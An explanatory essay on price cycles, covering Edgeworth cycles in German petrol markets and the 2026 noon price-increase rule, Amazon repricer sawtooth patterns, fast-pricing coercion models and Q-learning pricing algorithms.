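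Captive customers can have the same effect as Edgeworth's leftover buyers. Suppose two shops each have 50 captive customers, another 200 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, and nobody will pay more than $100. The cheaper shop again sells 250 units and the more expensive one sells 50. If the goods cost nothing and each shop assumes its rival's price won't change, undercutting stops being worthwhile at $20, as before.

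This simplified version shows why the length of the cycle might depend on costs. If each unit costs $25, a shop charging $100 makes $75 on each of its 50 captive customers, or $3,750. It could make the same by selling 250 units at $40, so it stops undercutting at $40 instead of $20. With cuts of $1, the price reaches that point in 60 steps instead of 80. The midpoint of the cycle rises from $60 to $70, so the $25 cost raises the average price by only $10.

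It also shows which shop should raise its price first. If one shop has 100 captive customers and goods cost nothing, it can always earn $10,000 by charging $100. To earn that much from 300 customers, it needs a price of about $33. So it will stop undercutting at about $33, while its rival would have continued to $20.

Fischer and colleagues derive the same three predictions from their full model: cycles shorten as costs rise, firms with more captive customers are more likely to start a cycle, and prices rise by less than costs do. They found all three in station-level petrol prices from Germany, and note that alternative theories do not predict the third. The second prediction differs from Maskin and Tirole's symmetric example, where both firms are equally likely to start a cycle.

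Prices can settle even when sellers have loyal customers. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) models such a market with operating costs and a limited set of prices, and finds stable prices above cost unless the sellers' supplier charges an exorbitant price. Cycles appeared in only some of its numerical examples.

### Do cycles help firms coordinate?

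Regulators have often suspected that price cycles are a form of collusion because the sharp increases look arranged. Coordination could help with the standoff at the bottom of the cycle. In Maskin and Tirole's example, joint profit would rise from $4.67 to $5 a period if one firm always raised its price immediately. But that firm would earn $14 a cycle and its rival $16, so each would prefer the other to raise its price first.

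Firms may coordinate price increases by following a leader or using a regular day, without explicit agreement. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) examines such coordination among petrol retailers in Perth, Australia. Large, rare price changes may also help by showing that a firm is committed to its new price. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites evidence from Italian petrol stations that such changes can make coordination easier.

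Maskin and Tirole wrote that their model "can be viewed as a theory of tacit collusion", because profits stay well above the competitive level. In *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021), Holt, Igami and Scheidegger lean toward interpreting the same cycle as competition between forward-looking firms. Economists now usually reserve the term "tacit collusion" for arrangements in which firms monitor each other and punish cheating, neither of which plays much part in the cycle. The legal distinction depends instead on explicit communication, and researchers have documented similar cycles both with and without proven price-fixing.

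Profit margins have not settled whether price cycles reflect stronger or weaker competition. Holt and colleagues had research assistants label fuel stations' price records as cycling or not. Margins were higher where prices cycled in two Australian states, but lower in Germany. Several automatic detection methods gave the opposite result for Germany, so some of the disagreement in earlier research may come from how researchers measured cycles. Even with perfect measurement, comparing margins would not be conclusive, because the stations without cycles might be competing hard or charging a constant monopoly price.

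Market structure is similarly ambiguous evidence about whether cycles are a sign of collusion. Samphantharak and co-authors (2009) studied 115 US cities and found that cycles were much less common in both the most and the least concentrated petrol markets. Their rarity where there are few sellers suggests that cycles aren't simply a sign of collusion, though sellers in those markets may be coordinating on a constant price instead.

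The timing of price increases should be more informative. Holt and colleagues point out that the time prices spend at the bottom has to vary in Maskin and Tirole's cycle, because if one firm always raised its price first, the other would always wait. Increases on the same weekday regardless of costs would favour coordination, while increases that came sooner when costs rose, and usually from the seller with the most captive customers, would favour the captive-customer account. A consistent leader would fit both, so it would help to see whether the leader changes when the number of captive customers does.

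Sales figures could provide a sharper test. With enough captive customers, a seller profits from raising its price even if nobody follows. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the first firm to raise its price sells nothing until its rival raises its price too, and a coordinated increase also depends on the others following. Sales at the first station to raise its price, in the minutes or hours before its rivals respond, would therefore help show whether the increase was profitable before they followed. Researchers would need exact times as well as sales data, because daily averages can hide which station moved first. *How to Reach the Paradise?* (2025) uses second-by-second data to study which petrol station starts the cycle.

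## What has automated pricing done to petrol price cycles?

Petrol prices moved in cycles long before stations had pricing software that learns. The economist Michael Noel found these cycles in Canadian price records from the 1990s. Each consisted of many small cuts followed by one large increase. In Perth, where the law requires each station to keep its price fixed for a day, Byrne and de Roos found cycles that eventually lasted exactly a week.

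In Germany, the number of petrol price cycles rose from one a day to seven or eight, and by early 2026 stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, according to figures from the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority, cited in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026). A typical cycle therefore lasted about three hours and contained roughly three price changes per station, one up and two down.

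Germany has about 15,000 stations, so this comes to more than 300,000 price changes a day. People could hardly have made them all by hand, but simple if-then rules could have, without any learning. Other things also changed in those years. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the Bundeskartellamt almost immediately, and the data go to price-comparison apps, where rivals can see them. Shell began a price-matching policy in 2015 (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). Self-learning software became widely available only in 2017. A rule that reacts to rivals' prices can run as often as new prices arrive, so the reporting law alone could have sped up the cycles. We can't tell from the number of cycles how much of the increase came from software.

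### Finding the stations that used software

In a 2024 *Journal of Political Economy* study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu tried to measure how the software affected competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the final version. According to the developers, the software trains on past prices, sales and costs, then keeps learning from the results of the prices it sets. Most customers let it run without human intervention. German stations widely adopted software from a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024).

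No public record shows which stations adopted such software or when, so the researchers inferred it from changes in how each station set its prices. They used four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of reactions to rivals, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. For each marker, they tested every week as a possible break and chose the one with the clearest change in the station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if the chosen weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test.

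Some of these matches could be coincidence. If the four weeks were unrelated and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in the three years, roughly a quarter of stations would have at least two that close together. The timing is better evidence than the 20 percent figure. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software, whereas chance matches would be spread over the whole period.

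Adopters may also have differed from other stations to begin with. A station with a better manager, for example, might both buy software and earn higher margins. To account for this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margin in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office that supports the software makes it cheaper for all its stations. This works only if the head office didn't change anything else that affects margins at the same time. If a brand introduced software together with a new pricing policy, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy. In the 2021 draft, the researchers also tried local broadband quality as an instrument and found somewhat larger effects.

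### What happened to margins

Adopting automated pricing software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 percent. The increase came from stations with competitors nearby. If the software had only predicted demand or costs better, stations without nearby competitors should have gained too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some of the stations adopted automated pricing. Where all of them did, margins were almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had. After adoption, stations in these markets were more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase.

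Undercutting can become pointless when a rival responds within minutes, because the cut brings in few extra sales and leaves both sellers with a lower price. Assad and colleagues found in the 2021 draft that when both of two competing stations had adopted automated pricing, the more expensive one became less likely to undercut the other. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit software slowly learning that undercutting was unprofitable.

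The same evidence has other possible explanations. Any event that changed pricing at every station in a small town, such as the end of a local price war, would look like joint adoption and also raise margins. Clark and Ershov note that nobody outside the companies can see which algorithm each station uses. Two stations with the same software supplier might coordinate through it, while two with different suppliers would have to adapt to each other. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the software firms or petrol brands behaved anticompetitively.

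The estimates also changed between versions. An early working paper by Assad and the same co-authors estimated that margins rose 9 percent at stations with competitors, and 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted automated pricing. The 2021 draft used three markers of adoption instead of four, classed about 30 percent of stations as adopters, and raised the estimate for those two-station markets to 38 percent. In small markets, all three versions found higher margins only where every station had adopted, so that pattern is more reliable than any one percentage.

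These findings don't show whether the software increased the number of daily price cycles. The study identified adopters partly by how many times they changed prices, so finding that adopters changed their prices differently would be circular. The study is about margins, and it remains the best evidence from a real market on that question.

### Which station raises its price first?

Kahl and Wein's *How to Reach the Paradise?* uses second-by-second data from one German town. There, brand mattered more than price considerations in which station raised its price first, how large the increase was, and whether it succeeded. A station's services and location also mattered, but less than brand.

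This fits better with certain brands acting as leaders, perhaps because a head office sets prices for many stations, than with each station waiting until its own price becomes unprofitable and then raising it sharply. It also fits the captive-customer explanation, since drivers with a company fuel card or a loyalty scheme may stay with a brand when its price rises. Data from one town can't separate these explanations, and different brands may lead elsewhere.

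### How the choice of method changes the conclusion

Economists who want to know whether cycles raise margins must first decide which stations' prices are cycling. Most have looked for asymmetry, with rare large increases and frequent small cuts. Holt and colleagues point out that a cycle must be asymmetric, but other price patterns can be too. If a station's costs jump once and then drift down for a month, its price may do the same even if the station isn't reacting to competitors.

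Holt and colleagues formalised four existing methods for detecting price cycles and developed six more. Some of the new methods use spectral analysis, which splits a price series into waves of different lengths to find any that stand out, and others use machine learning. Most of the ten methods worked well on data from Western Australia and New South Wales, but only a few could detect the subtler German cycles, which helps explain why the methods gave different results for German margins.

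The German data contained one price per station per day, so they could reveal a pattern lasting several days but not one that repeats every three hours. No method could use these data to determine whether the fast cycles helped or hurt drivers.

### A rule that limits price increases

Since 1 April 2026, German stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. The government wanted to make prices more predictable during an oil crisis that began with the Iran war in late February. A committee paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, cited the Bundeskartellamt's concern about how often stations changed their prices.

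The rule is a useful test because it restricts only one half of the loop. Germany limited how often stations could raise prices but left them free to undercut each other. If stations obeyed, the number of cycles had to fall to one a day, but they could still choose how high to set the noon price and how far to cut it afterwards.

Stations mostly obeyed the rule. The Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the federal government's answer to parliamentary questions, reports that under 3 percent of price changes in the first month broke it. Well over 90 percent of these violations fell between 11:30 and 12:30, and the government suspects that technical problems caused at least some of them. Jung and colleagues found that prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times.

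Price changes per station fell from 20–22 a day to six or seven. Assuming every station took part in every earlier price cycle, cuts per station fell from about 13 or 14 a day to five or six. The law did not restrict cuts, but stations probably make fewer because they can no longer reverse a cut before the next noon.

### Fewer changes, larger swings

Whether prices became less volatile depends on whether one measures how often they move or how far. The Bundeskartellamt's July notice, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), reports markedly fewer price fluctuations. But a month earlier, the motoring association ADAC had found that price jumps were larger than ever, according to ntv's *12-Uhr-Regel treibt Spritpreisdifferenz auf Rekordniveau* (2026).

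Replacing a station's many small daily price increases with one was likely to make price swings larger. Before the rule took effect, the price portal benzinpreis.de estimated in *Analyse 12h-Spritpreis-Regel* that a station's increases added up to 31.7 cents a litre per day, or about four cents per cycle. To keep the same average price with a single increase, a station would have to raise its price by about 30 cents at noon. If cuts then undid that increase before the next noon, the day's highest and lowest prices would be about 30 cents apart. This 30-cent swing was a forecast.

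Drivers can now predict the cheap hours, which run from about 7 a.m. until noon. The rule helps drivers who can choose when to fill up, while anyone who needs fuel in the early afternoon pays the highest price of the day.

### Did the average price rise?

Jung and colleagues used data from nearly all German stations to compare the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after it, a period running from 18 March to 15 April. They calculated each station's margin by subtracting taxes and the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region, a major trading hub, from the station's price.

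With controls for weekdays and holidays, the margin on standard petrol rose by 5.7 cents a litre (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3 to 8 cents). The increase reached about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by an estimated 2.3 cents, but they had fluctuated so much before the rule that this could be noise. Petrol margins rose by about 0.8 cents less at large brands than at small and independent ones, and by 1.2 cents more in southern Germany than in the west. Justus Haucap, one of the researchers, suggests in ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* that large companies raised margins less because they are more likely to attract competition authorities' attention.

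This estimate has no comparison group. The rule applied to every station from the same day, so the researchers had to assume that margins would otherwise have followed their earlier trend, which is a strong assumption in the second month of an oil crisis. ZEW notes that petrol prices had adjusted to the war more slowly than diesel prices, so some of the April increase may have been a delayed adjustment. But petrol margins had been fairly steady in March and rose as soon as the rule began. The rule probably caused at least part of the initial jump, but two weeks of data can't show how long the effect lasted.

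However, the Bundesregierung reports that in the following weeks the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April, and then dropped to about its late-March level, while the gap between wholesale petrol and crude oil rose in early April and stayed higher. The government doesn't specify in its answer which wholesale prices it used. If they were German prices, some of the increase that Jung and colleagues measured may have gone to refineries or wholesalers, because a margin measured against prices in the Rotterdam area also includes their margins.

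Posted prices also don't show what drivers actually paid. If many people moved their purchases to the morning, the average price per litre sold rose by less than the average posted price. In Jung and colleagues' hourly estimates, the rule's effect was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, but this doesn't mean that 7 a.m. prices fell by 5 cents. Philipp Denter's *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* compares petrol prices in Berlin in the two weeks before and after the change. Average prices were higher afterwards at every hour, even though crude oil was about a cent cheaper.

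### Why a limit on increases might raise prices

Denter's explanation is that stations have a reason to start with a high price, because they can cut it later in the day but can't raise it until the next day.

The model has one station and two periods, each either busy or quiet. Suppose the station sells 10 − p units in a busy period and 6 − p in a quiet one, where p is its price above cost. If it can change its price freely, it earns the most by charging 5 when busy and 3 when quiet. Under the rule, its price in the second period can't be higher than in the first. If the first period is quiet and the second has an even chance of being busy, the best opening price is about 3.67. The station then stays at 3.67 if the second period is busy and drops to 3 if it's quiet.

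The rule leaves the average price over the two periods unchanged at 3.5, because its higher price in the first period offsets its lower price in the second. Drivers as a group are better off, because more of them buy in the second period, when the rule holds the price down.

The average price rises only if busy and quiet periods are very different. If the station can sell just 2 − p units in a quiet period, its preferred prices are 5 when busy and 1 when quiet. Under the rule it charges 5 even when the first period is quiet, so the average price after a quiet start doubles from 2 to 4, but the station sells nothing in the quiet period. In this model, the average price rises only when the station is willing to give up all its quiet-period sales, which is a poor description of petrol stations at midday. Denter expects the incentive to be stronger when one increase has to last for more than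 two periods.

The model also leaves out competition, which may matter more here. At the bottom of Maskin and Tirole's cycle, each station waits for a rival to raise its price first, because going first is risky. The noon rule removes much of that risk, since every station can raise its price at the same moment and knows that its rivals can too. A station that doesn't must wait a day for another chance. The law may therefore have solved a coordination problem for the stations, including those without pricing software. Jung and colleagues also mention that predictable prices could make tacit coordination easier.

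### Austria and later assessments

Germany borrowed the idea from Austria, which has limited stations to one price increase a day since 2011. Unlike Germany, which publishes every station's prices, Austria publishes only those of the cheaper half, which gives stations an extra reason to keep their prices low.

The Austrian evidence is mixed. Denter cites a study by Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert that found lower prices, especially for petrol. The study used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of places without the rule, to estimate what would have happened in Austria without it. Jung and colleagues cite the same study but say the overall evidence shows no clear effect on average prices. In a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller, the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits. A synthetic control for Germany would need countries that the oil crisis affected similarly, and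 it would have to account for a two-month German fuel tax cut that began on 1 May.

Opinion in Germany has turned against the rule. In August, dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reported that about two thirds of the independent stations that responded to a trade association survey wanted to abolish it. This is surprising if independents gained the most, but a higher margin per litre may not raise profits if drivers buy elsewhere or only in the morning. When the upper house of parliament discussed the rule in September, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that drivers now knew the best time to fill up but that prices had not fallen as hoped. The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported that most participants in a discussion at the economy ministry also favoured abolition.

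The law requires an evaluation after one year. Abolishing the rule, preferably when oil prices are calmer, would provide a second test of its effects. If the rule caused the rise in petrol margins, margins should fall once stations can again raise their prices at any time. How quickly the old three-hour cycles returned would also show how readily the stations' current pricing systems produce them.

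## What happens when repricing software meets repricing software online?

Outsiders can't see which algorithms petrol companies use to set prices, but anyone with an online shop can buy a repricer and look through its settings. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) counted 185 of these products, some costing only a few dozen euros a month, from 130 firms. Some suppliers say their software learns from the market, while others offer fixed rules that the seller picks from a menu.

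### How a repricer works

On Amazon, all sellers of the same product share one page. Amazon chooses one seller for the featured offer, or Buy Box, and most customers buy from that seller. Price matters a great deal in this choice. Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, reports that a seller loses more than half of its demand through the featured offer if a rival cuts its price by 1 percent.

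Musolff compared the options in the most popular repricers and found them much alike. The seller chooses which rivals to compete with, whether to price below, level with or above them, and by how much. The seller also sets a minimum and a maximum price for each product. The fly book's sellers had no such maximum.

Sellers usually set the repricer to undercut whoever holds the featured offer when they have lost it. After the seller wins it back, the repricer can keep the price where it is or raise it gradually to find the highest price that still wins. If a rival goes below the seller's floor, the repricer can stay at the floor or jump to the ceiling.

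Some repricers also raise the price to the ceiling at set times. Informed offers to do this during the hours when the seller has sold least, "in order to help drive prices up". In SellerSnap's example of its "Yo-Yo" rule, the price rises for 20 minutes every three hours.

### From price war to sawtooth

Suppose sellers A and B each pay $20 for a product, and whichever charges less gets the featured offer. Their repricers take turns undercutting each other by $1. A's repricer has a floor of $20. The table shows what happens if B's repricer has the same floor, and what happens if it instead raises B's price to $30 whenever the next cut would take that price below $24.

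| Move | Seller | Both stop at $20 | B resets to $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $29 | $29 |
| 2 | B | $28 | $28 |
| 3 | A | $27 | $27 |
| 4 | B | $26 | $26 |
| 5 | A | $25 | $25 |
| 6 | B | $24 | $24 |
| 7 | A | $23 | $23 |
| 8 | B | $22 | $30 |
| 9 | A | $21 | $29 |
| 10 | B | $20 | $28 |

Two sellers whose software keeps undercutting the other's price end up at $20 and make no profit. If each cut were one cent, the fall from $30 would take 1,000 cuts, or about three and a half days at one cut every five minutes.

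With the reset, prices form a sawtooth that repeats every eight moves. A follows B back up because $29 is now low enough to undercut B. If the cheaper seller makes one sale after each move, customers pay $25.63 on average, and A earns $27 per cycle while B earns $18. B earns less because it gives up the featured offer whenever it resets, but it still makes a profit.

At the bottom of the cycle, B always raises its price first because its settings require it, and A's repricer can't delay for a better outcome. This avoids the standoff in Maskin and Tirole's cycle.

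A's owner could earn more by fixing the price at $24. B would stay at $30, and A would make every sale and earn $32 over eight moves. A plain undercutting rule can't hold a fixed price because it follows every increase, but a resetting rule can if its owner sets the floor and ceiling to the same price. Musolff finds that two sellers with resetting rules also end up pricing at cost, provided the cuts are small, because each owner would rather hold a price just below the other's turning point than take part in the cycle. The sawtooth therefore needs one seller that resets and one that only undercuts. Adding a second undercutter also prevents it, because the two undercutters keep undercutting each other while the resetting seller stays at its ceiling.

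The seller that resets the price can choose the range of the cycle. If the top price earned less than the bottom one, the seller could gain by moving the whole range down, and if it earned more, by moving the range up. For example, suppose 20 − p customers buy at price p and the product costs nothing to supply. A monopolist would charge $10, and a cycle between $16 and $4 is centred on that price and brings in $64 at either end. In Musolff's model, the average price on the way down equals the monopoly price whenever profit falls off equally on both sides of it.

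Prices across a whole marketplace wouldn't necessarily reach the monopoly level. If sellers meet in random pairs, and half of them undercut while the other half reset, only half of the pairs will cycle and the rest will price at cost.

### The early simulations

Researchers predicted price wars of this kind before most shops had repricers. In the late 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart of IBM, Amy Greenwald and colleagues simulated markets in which software set the sellers' prices. In Greenwald and Kephart's *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), some buyers use a price-comparison program and take the cheapest offer, while others buy without comparing prices.

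The simulated sellers that always chose their best response undercut each other and then jumped back to a high price, for the same reason as the shops with captive customers.

Another type of seller ignored its rivals' prices. It kept moving its own price in the same direction while its profit grew, and reversed direction when profit fell. Markets made up of these simpler sellers had higher prices and profits. But a seller that calculated its best response could undercut them and earn more, so each owner had a reason to switch to the software that caused the price wars.

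The simulated sellers worked out when to jump, while a commercial repricer jumps at a floor that its owner typed in.

### What happened on Amazon

The best evidence on real repricers comes from Musolff, who used a repricing company's data to track Amazon sellers before and after they switched the software on. The sellers' prices fell by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

The timing suggests that rivals responded. On the first day, the seller's price dropped by about 7 percent while the lowest price in the market did not change. Two months later, the lowest price had also fallen, by about 9 percent. Sellers' prices had barely moved in the two weeks before they started using the software, which makes it less likely that they turned to it because competition was already getting tougher.

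The sellers initially held the featured offer about a quarter of the time. That share rose by 6 percentage points immediately and was 9 points above its starting level after two months. It's less clear that they made more money. Sales and profits seem to have fallen for the 4,035 offers with sales and cost data, although Musolff warns that these offers are not typical.

Resets, by contrast, raised prices. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller began resetting. The effect was weaker and less clear in more crowded markets, which fits the theory that extra undercutters disrupt the cycle.

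The increase took longer than the simple sawtooth would suggest. The resetting seller's highest daily price rose by about 13 percent immediately. Its rivals' highest prices had hardly changed after a month and were about 8 percent higher after three months. An undercutting repricer would have followed within minutes, so some of the later increase may have come from people who noticed the higher prices and changed their own settings.

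Sellers seem to time their price resets for when giving up the featured offer will lose them the fewest sales. In a typical day-long cycle, the price jumps between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time.

Cycling was still rare. Musolff counted only runs of at least four cycles, normally with seven or more steps each, so the count misses many irregular cycles. By this measure, a product had exactly one cycling offer 1.49 percent of the time. When at least one offer was cycling, two were cycling 35 percent of the time, far more often than coincidence would produce. The data end in early 2020, so they can't show how common cycles have become since.

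### Two repricers in a controlled test

*Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Bramante, 2024) describes an experiment that removes much of the doubt about which repricer was reacting to which. Bramante and three co-authors opened two seller accounts on an online marketplace, stocked a cheap product, and let different repricers compete with a price floor of 2.00 and a ceiling of 2.65. Each test lasted about a day and a half.

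In the first test, one account undercut the cheapest rival. The second account anticipated these cuts, since both prices usually changed together, every five or ten minutes. If the second account's price was 2.50, the undercutter would go to 2.48 next, so the second account went to 2.47 at the same moment. When it reached the price floor, it jumped to the ceiling, and the undercutter followed. Prices formed a sawtooth pattern lasting roughly two hours. The second account held the featured position 86.5 percent of the time.

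In theory it should have held it about 96 percent of the time, losing it only at each reset. Irregular delays in the marketplace's price updates let the undercutter win more often. An outside seller also dropped its price to 2.50 during the test, and the undercutter sometimes returned only to 2.48 because it was following that seller.

The researchers then replaced the account that anticipated its rival with a commercial repricer that its supplier advertised as artificial intelligence. The repricer held the featured position less than half the time against the plain undercutter. Prices still cycled, but more slowly, with each cycle lasting about eight hours because the repricer sometimes held or raised its price as prices fell. The software may have needed longer to learn, or may have had a longer-term objective. The test covered only one commercial repricer, and the researchers had set it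 to return to the ceiling whenever it reached the floor.

### When one seller reacts faster

Unlike the sellers described so far, large retailers often react at different speeds from one another. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the five, which the paper doesn't identify, could change a price within an hour. One changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning.

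The two fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than usual over the next three days, and the other fast retailer did so 34 percent more often. Comparing this with weeks when the slow retailer left the price alone makes it less likely that the retailers were all responding to something else. More recently, a study by Kim, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, found that Amazon stood out in how it responded to rivals' price changes, especially increases.

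Retailers that repriced less often charged more for identical products. Compared with the fastest, prices were about 10 percent higher at the retailer that repriced daily and about 30 percent higher at those that repriced weekly. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs did not explain most of the gap, but the slower retailers' customers may also have cared less about price.

In their model, a difference in speed can raise both firms' prices. The two shops from the section on stability each sell 70 − 2p₁ + p₂ units that cost $10 apiece to make, where p₁ is the shop's own price and p₂ its rival's. When both set prices at the same time, they charge $30 and earn $800 each. The result changes if one shop sets its price for the week and the other replies almost at once with its best response. The slow shop knows that if it raises its price, the fast one will raise its own a little too, so it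 will lose fewer customers than if its rival's price stayed the same. Its best price is therefore $31.43, and the fast shop responds with $30.36. The slow shop earns about $804 and the fast one about $829.

Prices in this market still settle, but at a higher level. Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller version of the model to the five retailers and estimated that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, compared with a market where all retailers set prices simultaneously. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about customers, because nobody observed the same retailers without the technology.

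### A fast algorithm that threatens its rival

In that model, the fast shop always makes its best response. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines what the fast shop could do if it committed to a rule in advance. Its rival cares only about profit in the current period, so it can't take part in ordinary collusion.

Suppose the fast shop charges $38 and keeps that price as long as the slow shop charges at least $39.50. If the slow shop charges less, the fast shop switches to its best response after a quarter of the week. Without this threat, the slow shop would cut its price to $32 and earn $968 a week. With it, the slow shop would earn at that rate for only a quarter of the week, and at $803 a week once the fast shop has dropped to $30.50, for an average of about $844. No other cut does noticeably better. Charging $39.50 earns the slow shop about $856,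 so it keeps its price there.

The fast shop earns $938. If the two had colluded to maximise their joint profit, each would have charged $40 and earned $900. The threat therefore gives the fast shop more than an equal share of a cartel's profit, without any agreement. In some versions of the model, customers are also worse off than under collusion.

The fast shop has to stick to its rule, because once the slow shop has set its price at $39.50, the fast one could earn more that week by dropping to about $32. Software that its owner rarely changes makes the commitment believable. The rival doesn't need to know about the threat. Brown and MacKay also model a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts towards whatever earns more. Each time it tries a lower price, the algorithm quickly cuts too, so the rival gains few extra customers and learns to charge more.

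The 2025 paper is theoretical and doesn't show that any retailer uses such a rule. For evidence on pricing speed, it cites Byrne and co-authors' study of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer track and respond to its rivals' prices quickly. They found that differences in pricing frequency raised prices.

### The same sawtooth in advertising auctions

Search engines created a similar loop when they began to auction the advertising space beside their results. On Overture, which later became part of Yahoo, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the highest bidder got the top position. At first, each advertiser paid the amount it bid. Advertisers could see rival bids and change their own at any time, and some used software to make the changes. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) found in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* that bids climbed in small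 steps, dropped sharply, and then began to climb again. This pattern reverses the retail sawtooth because an advertiser wins by bidding more.

For example, suppose the top position brings 200 clicks an hour and the second brings 100. A click is worth $1.00 to advertiser X and 80 cents to Y, and a third advertiser always bids 20 cents. X and Y outbid each other by a cent at a time until X reaches 50 cents. Y could take the top position for 51 cents and earn $58 an hour, but it could earn $59 by dropping to 21 cents and keeping the second position. Y drops, X follows to 22 cents, and they start outbidding each other again.

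Google introduced a different rule in 2002, and Overture later adopted it. Each advertiser paid only as much as it needed to beat the bid below. If X bids 70 cents and Y bids 50, X pays about 50 cents and Y about 20. X saves nothing by lowering its bid to 51 cents, and Y doesn't want the top position at 70 cents, so both bids can stay where they are.

The new rule weakened the cycle by removing the reward for lowering a bid slightly, even though advertisers could react as quickly as before. But Y could still raise its bid to 69 cents to make X pay more, and X might then prefer to drop into second place. Edelman and Ostrovsky found that strategic bidding continued on both search engines after the change.

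## Do self-learning pricing algorithms settle down?

Unlike a repricer with fixed rules, a self-learning algorithm works out its own rule by trying different prices and comparing the profits. Two such algorithms might learn that a price war lowers both sellers' profits, and stop undercutting each other. But Kutschinski, Uthmann and Polani (2003), in *Learning competitive pricing strategies by multi-agent reinforcement learning*, warned that sellers learning against each other could make a market more dynamic.

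"Settling down" can mean that the algorithms stop changing their rules or that prices stop moving. Prices can keep moving after the rules stop changing, because two fixed rules can produce an Edgeworth cycle.

### Learning against a learner

Most experiments with self-learning sellers use Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run payoff of charging each price in each state. The state is the information in the algorithm's memory, such as both sellers' prices in the last period. In that case, if each seller has 11 possible prices, there are 121 states and the table holds 1,331 estimates.

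After each period, the algorithm updates one estimate, for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α is the weight an algorithm gives to new experience, and the discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) set α at 0.15 and try values of δ from 0.5 to 0.99.

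Suppose both sellers charged $4 last period, and the algorithm now charges $3 while its rival stays at $4. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, who buy 10 − 3 = 7 units. Production costs nothing, so the algorithm earns $21. Suppose also that its old estimate for this move was $200, its best estimate in the next state is $220, and δ is 0.95. The new experience is then worth $21 + 0.95 × $220 = $230, and the estimate for the move rises to 0.85 × $200 + 0.15 × $230 = $204.50.

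The rival is learning too. The next time both prices are at $4 and the algorithm cuts to $3, the rival cuts to $2.50 and the algorithm sells nothing. If the algorithm's best estimate in the next state is now $200, its estimate for cutting to $3 falls to about $202. Customers and costs haven't changed, but the rival no longer responds as it did when the algorithm formed its earlier estimate.

In a market that doesn't change, a Q-learning algorithm with a full lookup table will find the most profitable policy if it tries every price in every state often enough. Sridharan and Tesauro point out in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions* that this guarantee no longer holds when several algorithms adapt at once. Each algorithm then faces a market that changes as the others learn, a problem researchers call non-stationarity.

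### Circling an equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors shows how two learners can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and neither could do better by being the only one to change strategy.

Suppose player A starts by playing each move a third of the time, while B plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Against B, paper earns A an average of 0.1 points, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.1. A common learning rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies the probability of each move by e to the power of its average payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After one update, A plays paper 36.7 percent of the time, rock 33.2 percent and scissors 30.1 percent. As A keeps moving towards paper, B does better with scissors. As B moves towards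 scissors, A does better with rock, which in turn makes paper better for B, and so on.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this cycling never ends for a large family of learning rules. Their proof treats learning as continuous instead of happening in separate rounds, and it covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the equilibrium uses every move. From almost any starting point, the players return infinitely often to probabilities arbitrarily close to those they started with.

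With multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, the product of all six probabilities, three for each player, never changes. That product is largest at the equilibrium, where every probability is a third, so players who start anywhere else can't reach it. No probability can shrink to zero either, because the product would then be zero.

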